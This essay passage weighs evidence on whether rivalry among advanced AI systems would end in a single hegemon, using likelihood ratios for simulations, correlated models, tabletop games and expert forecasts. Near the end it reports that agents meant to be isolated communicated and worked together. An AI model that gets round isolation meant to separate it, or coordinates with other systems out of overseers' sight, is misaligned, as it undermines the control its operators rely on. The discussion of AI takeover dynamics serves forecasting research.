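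Now suppose that the modeller fixed the model in advance and tested it on historical data, and that the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 4, and the forecast rises to 80 per cent. This matches the share of runs in the opening example only by coincidence. If the modeller had announced that hegemony in more than half the runs would count as a prediction of hegemony, the forecast would be 80 per cent whether the share was 60 or 95 per cent.

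No state-system simulation has justified figures like these. To justify them, a model might have to produce hegemony for about 80 per cent of the past systems that ended in it and for only 20 per cent of those that did not. Few past systems are available for this test, and with eight cases, someone who tossed a coin for each would classify six or more correctly about 14 per cent of the time.

Even a well-tested model of states may not apply to AI systems, given how differently they may grow, copy themselves and merge. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it applies and that its result is otherwise a coin flip. If hegemony is coming, the probability that the model produces it is

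0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59,

and if hegemony is not coming, it is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41.

The forecast therefore rises to only 59 per cent. For rivalry among states armed with AI, a forecaster might put the chance that the model applies at 60 per cent, which would raise the forecast to 68 per cent.

The coin flip is a generous assumption for a conquest model. If the model would produce hegemony 90 per cent of the time when it does not apply, a result of hegemony raises the forecast to only 56 per cent. A result that goes against the model's usual tendency is more informative. If several powers survived in the simulation, the forecast would fall to 30 per cent.

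The table adds a forecaster who starts at 10 per cent, to show that the same evidence can leave two people far apart.

| Model that produces hegemony | Likelihood ratio | Forecast from 50% | Forecast from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunable toy model | 1.17 | 54% | 11% |
| Fixed in advance and tested on data | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Tested, with a 30% chance of applying to AI, otherwise a coin flip | 1.44 | 59% | 14% |
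| Tested, with a 30% chance of applying to AI, otherwise hegemony 90% of the time | 1.26 | 56% | 12% |

### When several models agree

If five tunable toy models all end in hegemony, their combined weight as evidence depends on whether they are independent. They are independent if, once we know how AI rivalry will really end, one model's result gives us no further information about the others' results. The forecaster could then multiply by 1.17 five times, which gives a ratio of about 2.16 and a forecast of 68 per cent. But if all five share the assumptions that produce hegemony, such as permanent conquest, the first result determines the other four. The five models then count as one, and the forecast stays at 54 per cent.

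Many state-system simulations are closely related, since some reuse an older model's design and Cederman worked on several of them. Climate models pose a similar problem. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) warns that treating climate models with common components as independent can give some groups of models unfair weight. It recommends using knowledge of the models' structure and shared components to choose a subset that scientists can reasonably treat as independent. A forecaster could similarly count only one simulation from each group of related state-system simulations.

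*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) measured how much such overlap can matter among language models. Five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. If their errors had been independent, the number of "yes" votes per package would have had a variance of about 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. Dividing five by 3.1 gives the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. Applying that figure roughly to the five toy models would put the forecast at 56 per cent instead of 68.

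*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) gave sixteen models fifteen cases in which no answer was uniquely correct. By its measure of diversity, the panel was equivalent to 1.69 voices on average. A single model asked the same question repeatedly counted as 1.43, so the other fifteen models added very little. Sixteen independent toy models would raise a forecast from 50 to 92 per cent, but 1.69 of them would raise it to only about 56. People who run the same simulated crisis with several language models therefore risk moving a forecast too far if they treat each model's result as independent evidence.

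Philosophers call the study of this kind of agreement robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably does not come from the simplifications. The philosopher William Wimsatt showed why independence would help. If five models each have a 40 per cent chance of misleading us, and they fail independently, all five will mislead us only about 1 per cent of the time.

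Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, replies that scientists often learn from agreement among methods that are far from independent. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water in 1827, he first suspected something peculiar to that pollen. He then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants, and later in powdered minerals. The experiments were alike in most respects, but each ruled out another explanation. On Schupbach's account, a new model adds support when it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier models had not.

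Asking whether models share an assumption that could explain their result is more useful than counting how many agree. If five models without secession all end in hegemony, the lack of secession may be the reason, and a sixth model without it would not help. A model that allows secession could help a lot. Suppose it would produce hegemony with probability 0.6 if hegemony is coming and 0.3 if it is not. If it does produce hegemony, the forecast rises from 54 to 70 per cent, more than five independent copies of the original toy model would achieve.

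Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that Schupbach's account works for most models. Molecules hitting a pollen grain explain why Brown saw it move. But a future AI hegemon would not explain why a program written today ends in hegemony, unless the program reliably reflects how such rivalry works. Models with incompatible assumptions may not all be able to reflect it reliably.

Harris illustrates the problem with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and all of them have committed to giving the same answer. Agreement in Room B adds nothing to the first person's testimony. Likewise, agreement among five models that share their decisive assumptions adds nothing to the first model's result. Agreement in Room A is good evidence if the investigator knows that one person was a witness and that the others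 did not collude, because the witness must be among those who agree. For state-system simulations, however, nobody knows whether any of the models has the right rules for AI. Harris's objection limits Schupbach's explanation of why agreement helps, but a forecaster can still estimate the two probabilities directly.

*When Climate Models Agree* (Parker, 2011) considers several arguments for trusting a prediction on which climate models agree, and finds that none establishes that the prediction is likely to be true or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. Climate models draw on well-established physics. Toy models of states have no comparable theory behind them, so agreement among them should count for less. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen report that philosophers doubt we can learn about the world from a variety of toy models alone.

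Agreement among models still has some value. Lehtinen argues that when the same result follows from different assumptions, it can gain support through indirect links to evidence, though not a high absolute probability. Dethier thinks the problem in climate science is the reliance on agreement, not the models themselves, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative. One such use of state-system simulations is to compare runs with and without secession, even if the results differ.

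### Other evidence on the same question

Forecasters also have to weigh a simulation result against other evidence. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI, two teams play states and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Games often ended with several teams reaching the most advanced level of AI on the final turn, an outcome the paper calls multipolar.

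The rules make this outcome easy to reach. All the teams work through the same sequence of technologies and commit to their moves before the facilitator resolves them together. A public breakthrough, sometimes introduced by the facilitator, can put several teams within reach of the last technology at once. Because this happens on the final turn, the game ends before the players find out whether the rival systems coexist or one absorbs the others.

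The facilitators and players also shaped the results. Three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players often resisted scenarios in which a single company grew rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players may have had a realistic view of markets or had trouble imagining extreme outcomes. As evidence about polarity, the 43 games are therefore closer to one source than to 43, and their multipolar endings should get about as much weight as a result from a tunable toy model.

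The games are more useful for finding moves that modellers may have overlooked. Teams commonly stole AI models or research secrets from one another. States that were losing the race often started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance. Most conquest models don't include this fear of falling behind.

Expert forecasters can consider factors that no model includes, and they can build a track record on short-term questions. Their record on AI contains a large shared error, which averaging more forecasters would not remove. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 tournament in which the forecasts of AI capabilities and computing power that came due in 2024 or 2025 were all too low. They had made AI advance in the game faster than they expected, and the faster pace proved more accurate. The tournament forecasts were about the speed of progress, and nobody has a comparable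 record on polarity.

Unlike simulated outcomes, historical outcomes happened, and no modeller could tune them. There are too few cases to give a precise frequency of hegemony, and because they involve states, they may not apply to AI systems either. For rivalry among states armed with AI, though, the historical record probably deserves more weight than any existing simulation.

A correct proof in game theory shows exactly what follows from its assumptions, but a forecaster still has to find out whether those assumptions hold. For example, a proof that two states will race if a catastrophe would do them little harm does not establish how much harm it would do. Such a proof moves a forecast when it exposes an inconsistency in the forecaster's reasoning, or when someone measures the quantities it depends on.

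Observations of AI agents don't require an inference from states to AI systems. The evaluation organisation METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that many had worked together on shared projects. Cooperation between agents with similar goals is evidence about how easily AI systems could coordinate or merge, but much weaker evidence about what rivals would do.

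These sources overlap. Many players of Intelligence Rising worked on AI or were training to do so, experts read history and game theory, and language models are trained on a great deal of history, game theory and expert writing. Multiplying together a separate likelihood ratio for each source would repeat the mistake of counting related models as independent.

### What to measure

The most useful output of a toy model for a forecaster is probably a list of quantities to measure. Most of the quantities below come from the state-system simulations, and two come from models of AI rivalry.

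| Quantity | Why it matters | What to measure for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ups relative to takeovers | In the merge-and-split example, this ratio alone decides how often one state is left | How often copies of a system come to pursue different aims, and how often defeated systems return |
| Time to attack and time to defend | A leader wins if it can disable its rivals before they are safe | How long AI systems take to exploit and to repair the same security flaws |
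| Gains from capture | Captured resources make the next takeover easier | How much useful work an intruder can get from captured computers |
| Reach | One actor tended to dominate when everyone could reach everyone | How many rivals a system can attack directly |
| Speed of catching up | Fast followers can prevent a permanent lead | How many months pass before others match the leader, by research or by theft |
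| Help from allies | An alliance may fail if its members send too little | How many resources separately owned systems commit to one another's defence |

Researchers can already start measuring how long followers take to catch up with leaders, and running contests between attackers and defenders on isolated networks. It is much harder to test whether copies would keep the same aims over years of separate work.

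A simulation can suggest a measurement that moves a forecast more than the simulation's own result does. Suppose someone who fully trusted a model would put the chance of hegemony at 80 per cent if followers need more than two years to catch up, and at 30 per cent if they need less. A more cautious forecaster thinks the model has a 30 per cent chance of applying, and would put hegemony at 50 per cent if it doesn't. That forecaster should move to 59 per cent after learning that followers are slow, or to 44 per cent after learning that they are fast. Those two forecasts are 15 points apart, whereas the tunable toy model's result moved the forecast by only four points.

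### Reporting that would give a model more weight

Modellers could justify larger likelihood ratios by making it harder to get the answer they want. They could publish the rules, the range of settings and the definition of hegemony before the first full set of runs. The definition should include a date or a number of steps.

Modellers should also report every version they tried, because readers who see only the published one cannot tell whether it was chosen in advance or picked from several. Suppose each version of a good model has an 80 per cent chance of ending in hegemony if hegemony is coming, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. Its maker tries five independent versions and publishes one that ends in hegemony. The chance that at least one of the five does so is more than 99 per cent if hegemony is coming and 67 per cent if it is not. The published result should therefore raise a forecast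 of 50 per cent only to 60, whereas the same result from a single version chosen in advance would have raised it to 80.

Modellers could report how many powers survive at each setting and where the usual outcome changes, rather than one overall share of runs. A forecaster who has measured the cost of war could then look up the result for that cost without having to accept the modeller's mix of costs. Modellers could also help by naming the assumptions their model shares with earlier ones and the rival explanation it rules out.

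Finally, modellers could publish their code and ask another team to rebuild the model from the written description alone. Rerunning the same code would repeat any programming mistake, but a team that writes its own code might find it.
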